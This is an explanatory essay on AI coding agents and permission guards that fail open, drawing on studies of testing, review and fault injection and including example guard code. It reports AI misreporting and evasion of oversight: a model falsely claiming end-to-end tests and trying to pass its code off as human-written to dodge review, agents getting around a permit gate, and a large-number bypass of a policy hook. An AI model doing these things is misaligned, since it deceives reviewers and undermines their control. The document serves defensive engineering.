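Agents usually run their code before they submit it, and often revise it if they see an error. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works when an agent has only its own tests. They gave three agents 307 written specifications, with no existing code or tests, and then ran hidden functional and security tests on the results. Averaged over three programming languages, Codex's code passed both sets of tests on 15.6% of tasks, OpenHands's on 6.4% and Claude Code's on 2.9%.

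To find out why, the researchers read 30 failures by agents and 30 by models that had answered a prompt without tools. Nine of ten failures to control input involved an incomplete guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden inputs that didn't cover the attack. If a guard like this passed the agent's own scripts, the agent did not revise it. Most revisions dealt with problems such as missing imports or a server that wouldn't start.

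OpenHands submitted its work once its own tests passed. It revised its code on 15% of the Python tasks, and on those tasks it fell up to six percentage points further behind Codex, which used the same model. So the revisions do not seem to have fixed the faults the hidden tests checked for.

The incomplete guards in this study finished their checks but got the wrong result, whereas a guard that fails open allows the action without finishing its check. But an agent relying on its own tests would leave `may_delete` alone for the same reason, because both of its tests pass. Running the code could also lead the agent to make a guard worse. If the agent's working environment can't connect to the policy service, a guard with no error handling crashes. The agent may treat this as another start-up problem and catch the error. If its script then checks that Alice can delete her record, returning True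 is the quickest way to make the script pass.

Patir and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks of this kind. An agent working in an established project can also learn from existing tests and from other people's comments.

In another example, a test triggers a fault and still misses it. Two programs receive a request for a file they should not open. Both return nothing and exit normally, so a test that compares outputs can't distinguish them. But one rejected the request, while the other tried to open the file and failed. On a server where the file existed, the second program might have returned it.

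### Whether agents' changes come with tests

Agents don't seem to submit fewer tests than people do. *VeeReview* compared 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories. It used a simple rule to check whether each change to a program's logic had a new test or an existing test file with a similar name. 42.3% of the agents' changes and 48.4% of the people's had neither, although the researchers had predicted that agents would do worse. After they adjusted for the size of the change and whether it linked to a reported issue, the remaining difference could be due to chance.

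The rule would count `may_delete` as tested because two tests came with it. It can also count a change as tested when the existing test never runs the changed code. Two people labelled 25 pull requests by hand, and the rule matched their final labels only 44% of the time. Their original labels had agreed with each other little more often than chance, so the final labels may be wrong too.

The study also used a language model to judge three broader kinds of evidence, such as whether a change to the connection between two components came with a test of both together. The model tended to favour agents' pull requests too, but it matched the final labels only 4%, 32% and 60% of the time for the three kinds, below the study's minimum of 80%. *VeeReview* is therefore weak evidence that agents test more than people, and it doesn't show whether either group tests what happens in an outage.

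### What the agent tells the reviewer

A reviewer often starts with the agent's own description of the change. Anthropic tests how honest such descriptions are by giving a model the record of a coding session with obvious failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and asking it for a status report or pull request description. Some requests are neutral, and others start with praise, such as "Looks like you did a great job!" The model fails if it doesn't mention the problems.

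The test is meant to be hard because its records come from earlier training runs in which the model misled the user in its final summary, which may lead another model to do the same. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind and every other Claude model in the comparison far behind. Digital Applied's blog post about the card, *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), gives rates of 4.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

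Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on this test, but it reports that the new model is less likely than previous ones to falsely claim to have completed a task.

The sessions in the summary test are shorter than those in which Anthropic has seen similar failures, but the company expects the models to rank the same way in real use. The improvement matters for guards because a reviewer who is told about a failed test can investigate it.

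But the failures in this test were all visible in the record. An agent that has never seen `may_delete` run without the policy service can honestly write "all tests pass". The chance that a summary leaves out a fail-open guard could therefore be much higher than 4.6%.

Even an agent that notices a bad fallback value may describe it too mildly. In Anthropic's test with faulty measurements, one script counted people with no recorded age as zero years old. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected this and told the user. Claude Mythos 5 kept it and called it a "convention", though it warned that the zeros lowered the results and offered a one-line fix. This report was honest, but a reviewer is probably less likely to question a convention than a mistake. A reviewer could also fail to question a permission check if an agent described it as following the project's convention of allowing actions during an outage.

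The card also lists more serious lapses by Claude Mythos 5. In one case, it said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to claim that a human had written its code to avoid a second review. Anthropic doesn't say how common these lapses are.

### Models as reviewers

The first reviewer of an agent's code is often another agent. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' changes.

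Parris tested a model in this role by having MiniMax-M2 look for the same problems as the *AIRA* scanner. Both examined code from the largest of the six business systems:

| Code examined | Files | Scanner's findings | Model's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole repository | 1,124 | 3,297 | 0 |
| Runtime engine | 28 | 222 | 5 |
| Programming interface | 58 | 250 | 6 |
| Three single files | 3 | 89 | 6 |

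*AIRA* describes the result as a ratio of 44 to 1, which appears to come from the runtime engine alone (222 to 5). Parris suggests that models hide failures when they review code as well as when they write it. The table is weak evidence for this. The model's zero findings for the whole repository mean very little, because the repository was too long for the model's prompt and the software cut off part of the code.

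The three single files fitted in the prompt, so they make a fairer comparison. Even there, counting findings exaggerates the gap, because the scanner counts every hit, while Parris asked the model for a result on each check. In one file the scanner had 34 findings and the model had six, but the model also reported five of the seven failed checks that the scanner found. Across all three files, the scanner reported 22 failed checks, and the model reported five of them.

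The scanner and the model disagreed on the remaining 17 checks, and *AIRA* does not report that anyone read the code to find out which was right. Parris acknowledges that the scanner flags some code that is harmless in context, so the model may have been correct to pass it. But the model also consistently passed the check for swallowed exceptions, which a scanner can usually recognise. It may have missed them or classed them as acceptable. Parris tested only one model, on code from the project that first suggested the hypothesis.

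Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied review inside agent programs in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. They ran seven of these programs on 150 Python security tasks, which gave 1,030 usable runs. In 170 of the runs, they confirmed that the code passed the available functional checks but still contained a security flaw.

Four of the seven programs divide the work among several agents with different roles, such as planner, engineer and reviewer. These programs accounted for 115 of the flaws, and in at least 87 of those cases a reviewer was active but did not stop the flaw. In one task, the code had to return a file that the user named. The planner divided this into reading the file and formatting the response, but left out any restriction on which folder the file could come from. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it did everything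 in the plan.

A reviewer could miss a fail-open guard in the same way. If the plan says to delete the record when the policy service permits it, `may_delete` does everything in the plan.

The 170 cases can't show how often reviewers succeed, because the sample contains only flaws that reviewers missed. If reviewers had caught 900 of 1,000 flaws, a study of the other 100 would still find that reviewers had missed every one.

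The three programs with a single agent produced 55 flaws in 450 planned runs (12%), while the programs with several agents produced 115 in 600 (19%). Part of the difference comes from extra files, such as configuration templates, that the larger programs generate. Leaving out flaws that an agent newly introduced lowers the rates to 10% and 12%. So dividing the work among several agents, usually with a reviewer, did not produce safer code than one agent working alone, although the comparison is rough because the programs differ in many other ways.

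Every agent in the study used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model far weaker than current ones, so today's reviewers may do much better. The study covered many kinds of flaws, including weak encryption and passwords written into the code, but none of its ten categories covers guards whose checks are inconclusive.

The study used one model throughout, so the reviewer probably had the same blind spots as the engineer. On 26 of the tasks, at least three programs had the same type of weakness, and these make up 107 of the 170 cases. Bai and colleagues point out that the shared prompts and tasks could also explain the repetition.

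Shared blind spots would make extra reviewers less useful. Suppose one reviewer misses 40% of faults. If a second also misses 40%, for unrelated reasons, only 16% of faults will get past both. But if the second is a copy of the same model reading the same change, it may miss nearly all the faults the first one missed, and the share that gets past both could stay close to 40%.

A model's review can also vary from one run to the next. When *VeeReview* had its model judge 19 pull requests three times each with identical input, a quarter of the comparisons between runs gave different ratings. In 21 of 77 cases where the model said a change had no new test, the change did include a test file. The model was Qwen3 32B, which is much smaller than the leading models.

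### Human reviewers

Many projects also require a person to approve each change. That person usually reads the lines that changed, which may not include the guard. Suppose a server looks up users' roles in a directory, and the directory sometimes goes down and fills the logs with errors. An agent tidies this up (a minus sign marks a line it removed, and a plus sign marks one it added):

```diff
 def get_role(user):
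-    return directory.lookup(user)
+    try:
+        return directory.lookup(user)
+    except DirectoryError:
+        return None
```

On its own, this looks like an improvement. But a file that the agent did not edit contains this guard:

```python
if get_role(user) != "suspended":
    delete(record)
```

Before the change, a directory outage made `get_role` raise an exception, so the record was not deleted. Now `get_role` returns None during an outage, and because None does not equal "suspended", a suspended user can delete the record. The guard now fails open instead of closed, although its own code has not changed.

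The agent may even have tested the outage by disconnecting the directory and confirming that `get_role` returns None. That test passes, and its name would reassure a reviewer. To catch the fault, the reviewer would have to find all the code that calls `get_role` and check how it handles None.

People do catch some faults in error handling. In one Claude Code pull request, for example, a developer turned a warning into a fatal error. But the study that reported this case did not count how often reviewers raised error handling, and *VeeReview* measured the evidence in pull requests, not reviewers' comments on them. So neither study can show whether people comment on error handling less often when an agent wrote the code.

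People also write a smaller share of the review comments on agents' pull requests than on pull requests written by people, which may mean that they give agents' changes less attention. But the share could also be smaller because reviewing agents comment more on agents' pull requests, even if people comment just as much.

Counting comments would still miss the faults that nobody noticed. Researchers could measure those by giving reviewers changes like the one to `get_role`, telling half that an agent wrote the code and the other half that a person did, and recording how many in each group ask what happens when the directory is down.

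## How to make a guard block when it breaks

OWASP's *4.1.5 Access controls fail securely including when an exception occurs* states the goal in a form testers can verify, and it applies even at the lowest of OWASP's three security levels. To meet it, a programmer can write the code so that the action runs only if the check completes and passes. Any other outcome, including an error nobody anticipated, then leaves the record unchanged.

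### Building the guard

The original `may_delete` could return only True or False, so it had no value for "the policy service is down". A sounder guard can return permit, block or missing. Both block and missing stop the deletion, but the user needs to know that a block means they lack permission, whereas a missing verdict means somebody needs to repair the policy service.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, use the same three values in software that checks agents' work. They found that the right value can depend on who was responsible for a file. If the agent wrote a file that isn't valid JSON, the check should reject it and let the agent try again. If the check's own reference file isn't valid JSON, trying again is pointless. Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their checks treated an agent's empty or malformed file as a fault in the check, so runs ended even though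 the agent could have fixed the file, and 84 of 233 planted faults were left out of the error rate.

The verdict should start as "missing", and only a valid reply should change it. The version of `may_delete` with `suppress` started from "permit", so an error left the permission in place. If it had started from "missing", the same error would not have permitted the deletion.

A guard should also permit an action only if it has positive evidence that the check finished and had something to check. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in shipped code that had passed review that an agent could satisfy by removing what they were supposed to examine. One tested whether a set of accounts balanced and every transaction had a category. Both conditions hold if the agent deletes all the transactions. The repaired check has a list of the original transactions and confirms that they are still there.

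The policy service can show that it checked a request by returning a completion status, a copy of the request and the number of rules it applied. If that number is zero, the policy is empty.

Finally, the result needs an expiry time. Suppose a web server checks permission immediately but puts the deletion in a queue. If the queue is stuck for an hour, someone may have suspended the user in the meantime. The finished guard looks like this:

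```python
class Verdict(Enum):
    PERMIT = 1
    BLOCK = 2
    MISSING = 3

@dataclass
class Result:
    verdict: Verdict
    reason: str
    record_id: str
    expires: float

def check_delete(user, record):
    request = [user.id, "delete", record.id]
    expires = time.monotonic() + 30
    verdict, reason = Verdict.MISSING, "no valid reply"
    try:
        reply = policy_service.check(request, timeout=2)
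        finished = (
            reply["status"] == "complete"
            and reply["request"] == request
            and reply["rules_applied"] > 0
        )
        if finished and reply["decision"] == "permit":
            verdict, reason = Verdict.PERMIT, "policy"
        elif finished and reply["decision"] == "block":
            verdict, reason = Verdict.BLOCK, "policy"
    except Exception as error:
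        reason = repr(error)
    return Result(verdict, reason, record.id, expires)

def delete_record(record, result):
    if not (
        result.verdict is Verdict.PERMIT
        and result.record_id == record.id
        and time.monotonic() < result.expires
    ):
        log.warning("not deleted: %s", result)
        raise Refused(record.id)
    database.delete(record)
```

The second function enforces the result immediately before the deletion. It also catches some mistakes in the code that calls it. For example, if a programmer makes `check_delete` asynchronous and forgets `await`, `result` is an object with no `verdict`, so Python raises an exception and the record is not deleted.

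This works only if `delete_record` is the only way to delete a record. Using a database account that no other part of the program can access ensures this more reliably than a comment that programmers should call the right function. If someone else's program calls the guard, the guard also has to use that program's signal for blocking. For example, a Claude Code hook has to exit with status 2 when the verdict is missing.

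A correct policy can still fail if a program doesn't consult it when it should. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a system Shaw built to check agents' tool calls against a policy. Calls can reach the policy service by four routes, including a hook in a coding agent. Shaw sent 1,360 generated test cases through all four and found one defect. The hook couldn't encode whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, so it never contacted the policy service about calls that contained them.

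Sessions set to fail closed then refused the call. By default, though, sessions failed open, so they did not stop the call and only added one to a counter of missing records. An agent could therefore get around a correct policy by writing one very large number.

### Repairing the commit scanner

Pant's commit scanner, which had treated a crashed helper program as an empty list of forbidden patterns, needed several of the same changes in a shell script. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* describes three tests that the repaired scanner makes before it looks at a commit. In outline:

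```bash
policy="$(python3 helper.py)" || exit 1
[[ "$policy" == *"# END OF POLICY" ]] || exit 1
eval "$policy"
[[ -n "$patterns" ]] || exit 1
```

The first line stops the commit if the helper reports a failure. The second checks for a completion marker that the helper prints last, which catches a helper that stops partway but still exits with zero. The last line catches a helper that finishes without errors but loads an empty policy.

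Pant also rewrote the helper so that it no longer needed the missing add-on package, and confirmed that it produced the same policy under all three copies of Python on the machine. The later allowlist repair added a check that each pattern was valid. This check had to be in the scanner itself, because rejecting a bad pattern in a separate health check doesn't help if the scanner still accepts it.

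A hook that Git never starts can't block anything, so the scanner still needed a separate health check, which Pant calls a "doctor". The doctor confirms that Git will call the hook, that the patterns work in both programs that read them, and that the installed scanner matches its source code. It runs at installation, at the start of each working day and before the first commit on a new machine.

Someone also has to notice if the doctor stops running, so Pant recommends recording when it last completed a check and limiting how old that record may be. A missing record, an old record and a recent failure then show up as different problems.

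Pant published an exercise that lets readers try this without risking a real commit. It uses an invented scanner and 42 test cases, whose expected results were set before the scanner existed. The cases include a clean file that must pass, a forbidden marker that must cause a block, and broken helpers that must cause a block for a different reason. The exercise then introduces seven deliberate faults, such as accepting empty output from a failed helper. Each fault must make at least one test case fail, which confirms that the tests can detect it.

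Pant calls these "finite checks of a teaching example", so they don't show how reliable the real scanner is. To test that scanner, Pant staged harmless test changes in real repositories and checked whether Git refused the commit. An AI reviewer had found five ways an earlier version could fail open, and Pant added a test for each.

### Breaking the guard on purpose

Fault injection for the deletion guard can start with five faults and one normal request. Every row uses a person who is entitled to delete the record, so if the record survives, the fault must be the reason:

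| Fault | How to cause it | Expected verdict | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency missing | Shut down the policy service | Missing | Kept |
| Timeout | Delay the reply by ten seconds | Missing | Kept |
| Malformed reply | Cut off the reply halfway | Missing | Kept |
| Empty policy | Remove every rule | Missing | Kept |
| Stale result | Wait a minute before using a permit | Permit, but expired | Kept |
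| None | Change nothing | Permit | Deleted |

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks the prompts developers send to coding agents for confidential data. The guard blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, can't be reached, or returns a malformed reply or an unknown decision. The stated reason is that nobody can undo a leak, while a false block only inconveniences the developer.

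A faulty test setup can also hide a missing check. The software behind *No Task Fails Every Time* records a check that times out as a failure. But a misspelt server name could have made it silently drop a check, turning a failure into a pass. A survey of all 76 checks found no such mistake, and the software now stops if a name doesn't match.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) reports the most thorough fault-injection test of this kind. Oathpost is supposed to save a record of each decision before sending the decision to the agent's program. If it can't save the record, it returns an error. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including a crashed database, a full disk and a frozen policy engine. Across 70 runs, some without a fault, clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions, all of which had a matching record.

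Shaw then checked that the test could detect a lost record by changing a setting so that the database confirmed each write before the data reached the disk. When the database crashed, it lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs. The log's integrity check passed every time because the lost records were the newest and the rest of the log was intact.

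In a second set of runs, on the agent's side, Shaw killed the database, the policy service or a cache while a program was making tool calls. With the program set to fail closed, 364 calls didn't run, and all 5,799 that did had a recorded permission. These results apply only to programs with that setting.

Shaw repeated each condition only five times, on one laptop, and no guarantee failed in the five attempts with each fault. This summarizes the results better than counting the 125,112 decisions as independent successes, because a record is most likely to go missing in the fraction of a second around a crash.

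OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises against letting an agent write both security-critical code and its tests unless someone verifies them independently. A person could write the table of faults above, including the expected results, in a few minutes and leave the agent to write the code that runs it.

Even good tests miss kinds of fault that nobody planted. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a set of 209 faults to guide repairs to their checks, and the repaired checks caught all 209. When the researchers then created faults of a new kind, the same checks missed 23.3% of them.

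### Rules that search for "allow"

A code-checking program can look for fail-open handlers without running anything. A tutorial on DZone, a site for programmers, has a short rule that examines every `except` branch in a Python program and reports a critical fault if the branch contains `return True`. This would have found the old permission code in gptme. It would miss a branch that sets `allowed = True` or returns "ok", and it would also report this function:

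```python
def has_secrets(path):
    try:
        return scanner.run(path) != []
    except ScannerError:
        return True
```

Here `True` means the file may contain secrets, so the program won't publish it. The warning is a false alarm. If the last line were `return False`, the function would fail open and the rule would give no warning.

The three-valued guard allows a better rule, which reports any `except` branch that contains `Verdict.PERMIT`. This rule raises few false alarms because `Verdict.PERMIT` means the same thing everywhere.

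Trail of Bits' *Insecure Defaults*, a set of code review instructions for Claude Code, covers a related fault. It flags a program that uses a built-in password or key when the real one is missing from its settings, but treats the program as safe if it crashes instead.

A rule can also be badly written. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) describes a rule in the Java checker PMD that was meant to find code that deliberately raises a certain exception. The rule instead reported every mention of the exception, even in code that created the exception without raising it.

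### Written instructions and enforced checks

Many projects have a file of instructions that agents read at the start of each session. It could say that every guard must fail closed, but agents follow some instructions less reliably than others. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that most violations involved instructions that agents almost never followed. A spot check of a few instructions might therefore show perfect compliance and miss one that agents rarely follow. The study recommends automated checks for the instructions that a particular agent tends to break.

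In the accounting example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, the written instructions forbade the agent to delete transactions, but the original check would still have passed an agent that deleted them all.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) compared the two approaches in a personal repository of job applications, language notes and other records, where three agent programs worked daily for six weeks. The study lists 118 failures by these agents but has no category for guards that failed open. The largest group, 48, was outdated documentation, and only six were destructive or risky actions.

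One of the repository's safeguards was a script that checked each shell command before it ran. Logs from part of the period show that it blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete a folder and its contents, and all four attempted force pushes, which can overwrite other people's changes in Git. The study doesn't report whether the other six deletions were harmless or should have been blocked.

The script made mistakes in both directions because it searched the text of each command for forbidden patterns. It looked for `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved changes, but missed the same command written as `git -C <folder> reset --hard`. It also blocked an edit to a document that only quoted a forbidden command, and the same mistake happened again weeks later. The script returned a decision each time, so these were ordinary errors, not cases of failing open or closed.

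Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether past fixes still mattered by replaying five of the failures with and without their fixes, three times each, using Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure never occurred, even without the fix. The other completed task was to add a skill, a file of instructions for agents, to the repository. Without an automated check, the agent left the number of skills wrong elsewhere in the documentation all three times. With the check, Git rejected the commit and listed the wrong lines, and the agent corrected them in both runs it completed.

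A written rule about estimates worked less well with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which greatly overestimated how long a job would take in two of three runs, with or without the rule.

These results favour enforced checks, but only weakly. The check and the written rule dealt with different problems, on different models, in only a few runs. No run tried the destructive Git command, so the replays don't show whether the guard script was still needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites a larger study, ContextCov, in which turning written instructions into automated checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

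### Delivering requirements to the agent

Instructions can still help an agent write a better guard. In earlier tests, one sentence asking for secure code helped most models. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) tried more specific instructions. A server selected security requirements for each task and delivered them just before the model wrote the code. The requirements included checking outside input and failing in a controlled way, but they did not include ready-made solutions.

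Farinha used 59 Python tasks from DualGauge, the benchmark by Patir and colleagues, and 28 web applications from another benchmark, BaxBench:

| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 26 of 59 (44.1%) | 46 of 59 (78.0%) |
| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passed both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 |
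| BaxBench: working applications that resisted attack | 17 of 26 (65%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |

The security gain on DualGauge is so large that it is probably not due to chance, but the rise from 12 to 18 tasks that passed both kinds of test could be. On BaxBench, the percentage of working applications that resisted attack rose mainly because fewer applications worked. The number that both worked and resisted attack went from 17 to 18.

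Some applications failed the functional tests because they were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied. These are false blocks by the benchmark's standard, although many security engineers would want the same behaviour in a real product. Other failures were mistakes, such as a validator that rejected every valid input.

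The study also has a conflict of interest, since Farinha wrote the requirements. It doesn't show whether the guards fail closed, because both benchmarks attack only working programs. In the main BaxBench experiment, 25 of 28 programs written with the requirements had a general exception handler, compared with none of the 28 written without them. Such a handler could make a guard safer, or it could suppress the error that would have stopped the action.

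An instruction for the deletion guard can be more direct: "If the policy service gives no valid answer, keep the record and report that the check failed." The fault table can then show whether the agent followed it.

### When blocking causes the damage

A guard that fails closed can refuse a lot of legitimate work during a minor fault. In one of Shaw's experiments, a 50-millisecond delay in each direction between the policy service and its database left 88% of requests from the fail-closed role without a decision, because they queued for the database and timed out. Saving each record first also limited the system to about 58 decisions per second for one customer.

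When a guard wrongly blocks people too often, they start looking for a way around it, such as Git's option to skip the pre-commit hook. Pant therefore treats the rate of false blocks as part of a guard's security and aims to keep it near zero.

*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a guard that was easy to avoid but hard to get past in an emergency. This "permit gate" required every pull request to have a permit, a file that described the change and its risks and pointed to evidence that the tests had passed. Agents skipped, broke or got around the gate nine times. Meiklejohn responded with firmer instructions and then with a hook, but the hook worked only if the agent chose to install it. A later version locked everyone out. Each push created a new evidence file, and the gate then refused the push because a file had changed.

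In April 2026 an agent's change, which had a correct permit, made every page of Meiklejohn's app blank while people were using it to chat during a live concert. The tests had covered only the loading screen. A pull request to undo the change would have had to pass the permit gate and the other automated checks. Meiklejohn had no time for that and restored an earlier version directly through the hosting service.

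The gate was working, but its threshold for blocking was wrong for that action. Delaying a new feature by ten minutes does almost no harm, while delaying a repair during an outage can do a great deal. A release guard could have a faster route for restoring a version that has already passed and run successfully.

Other false blocks need a narrow exception. Pant's scanner sometimes has to accept files about forbidden words, including its own list of patterns. At first, an exception for a folder applied wherever the folder's name appeared in a path, so a decoy folder with the same name could hide a file from the scan. Pant then tied each exception to one exact location, so an exception for `policy/catalog` no longer covers `other/policy/catalog` or `policy/catalog-copy`. The search for passwords runs on every file, regardless of exceptions. Each exception should also have two tests, one to check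 that a legitimate file passes and one to check that a similar forbidden file is still blocked.

For situations that nobody predicted, a person needs a way to overrule the guard. In the deletion example, an override can produce the same kind of result as the policy service:

```python
def override(person, record, reason):
    journal.write(person.id, record.id, reason)
    return Result(
        Verdict.PERMIT,
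        f"override by {person.id}: {reason}",
        record.id,
        time.monotonic() + 300,
    )
```

This permits one deletion of one record within five minutes, and `delete_record` still checks the record and the time. The program writes the journal entry first, so if the write fails, the exception prevents the override. The journal should be a file on the same machine, because the emergency may include a network failure. When Oathpost fails open, it similarly saves a note to the local disk before the call runs. In the runs where Shaw killed a service, every call that ran without a timely decision left such a note.

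The agent must not be able to call `override` itself. A name typed into a form is poor proof that a person approved the deletion, given that Claude Mythos 5 once tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a review. A physical security key that only the person holds is better. Someone should also read the journal regularly, because ten overrides for the same reason probably mean one of the guard's rules is too broad.
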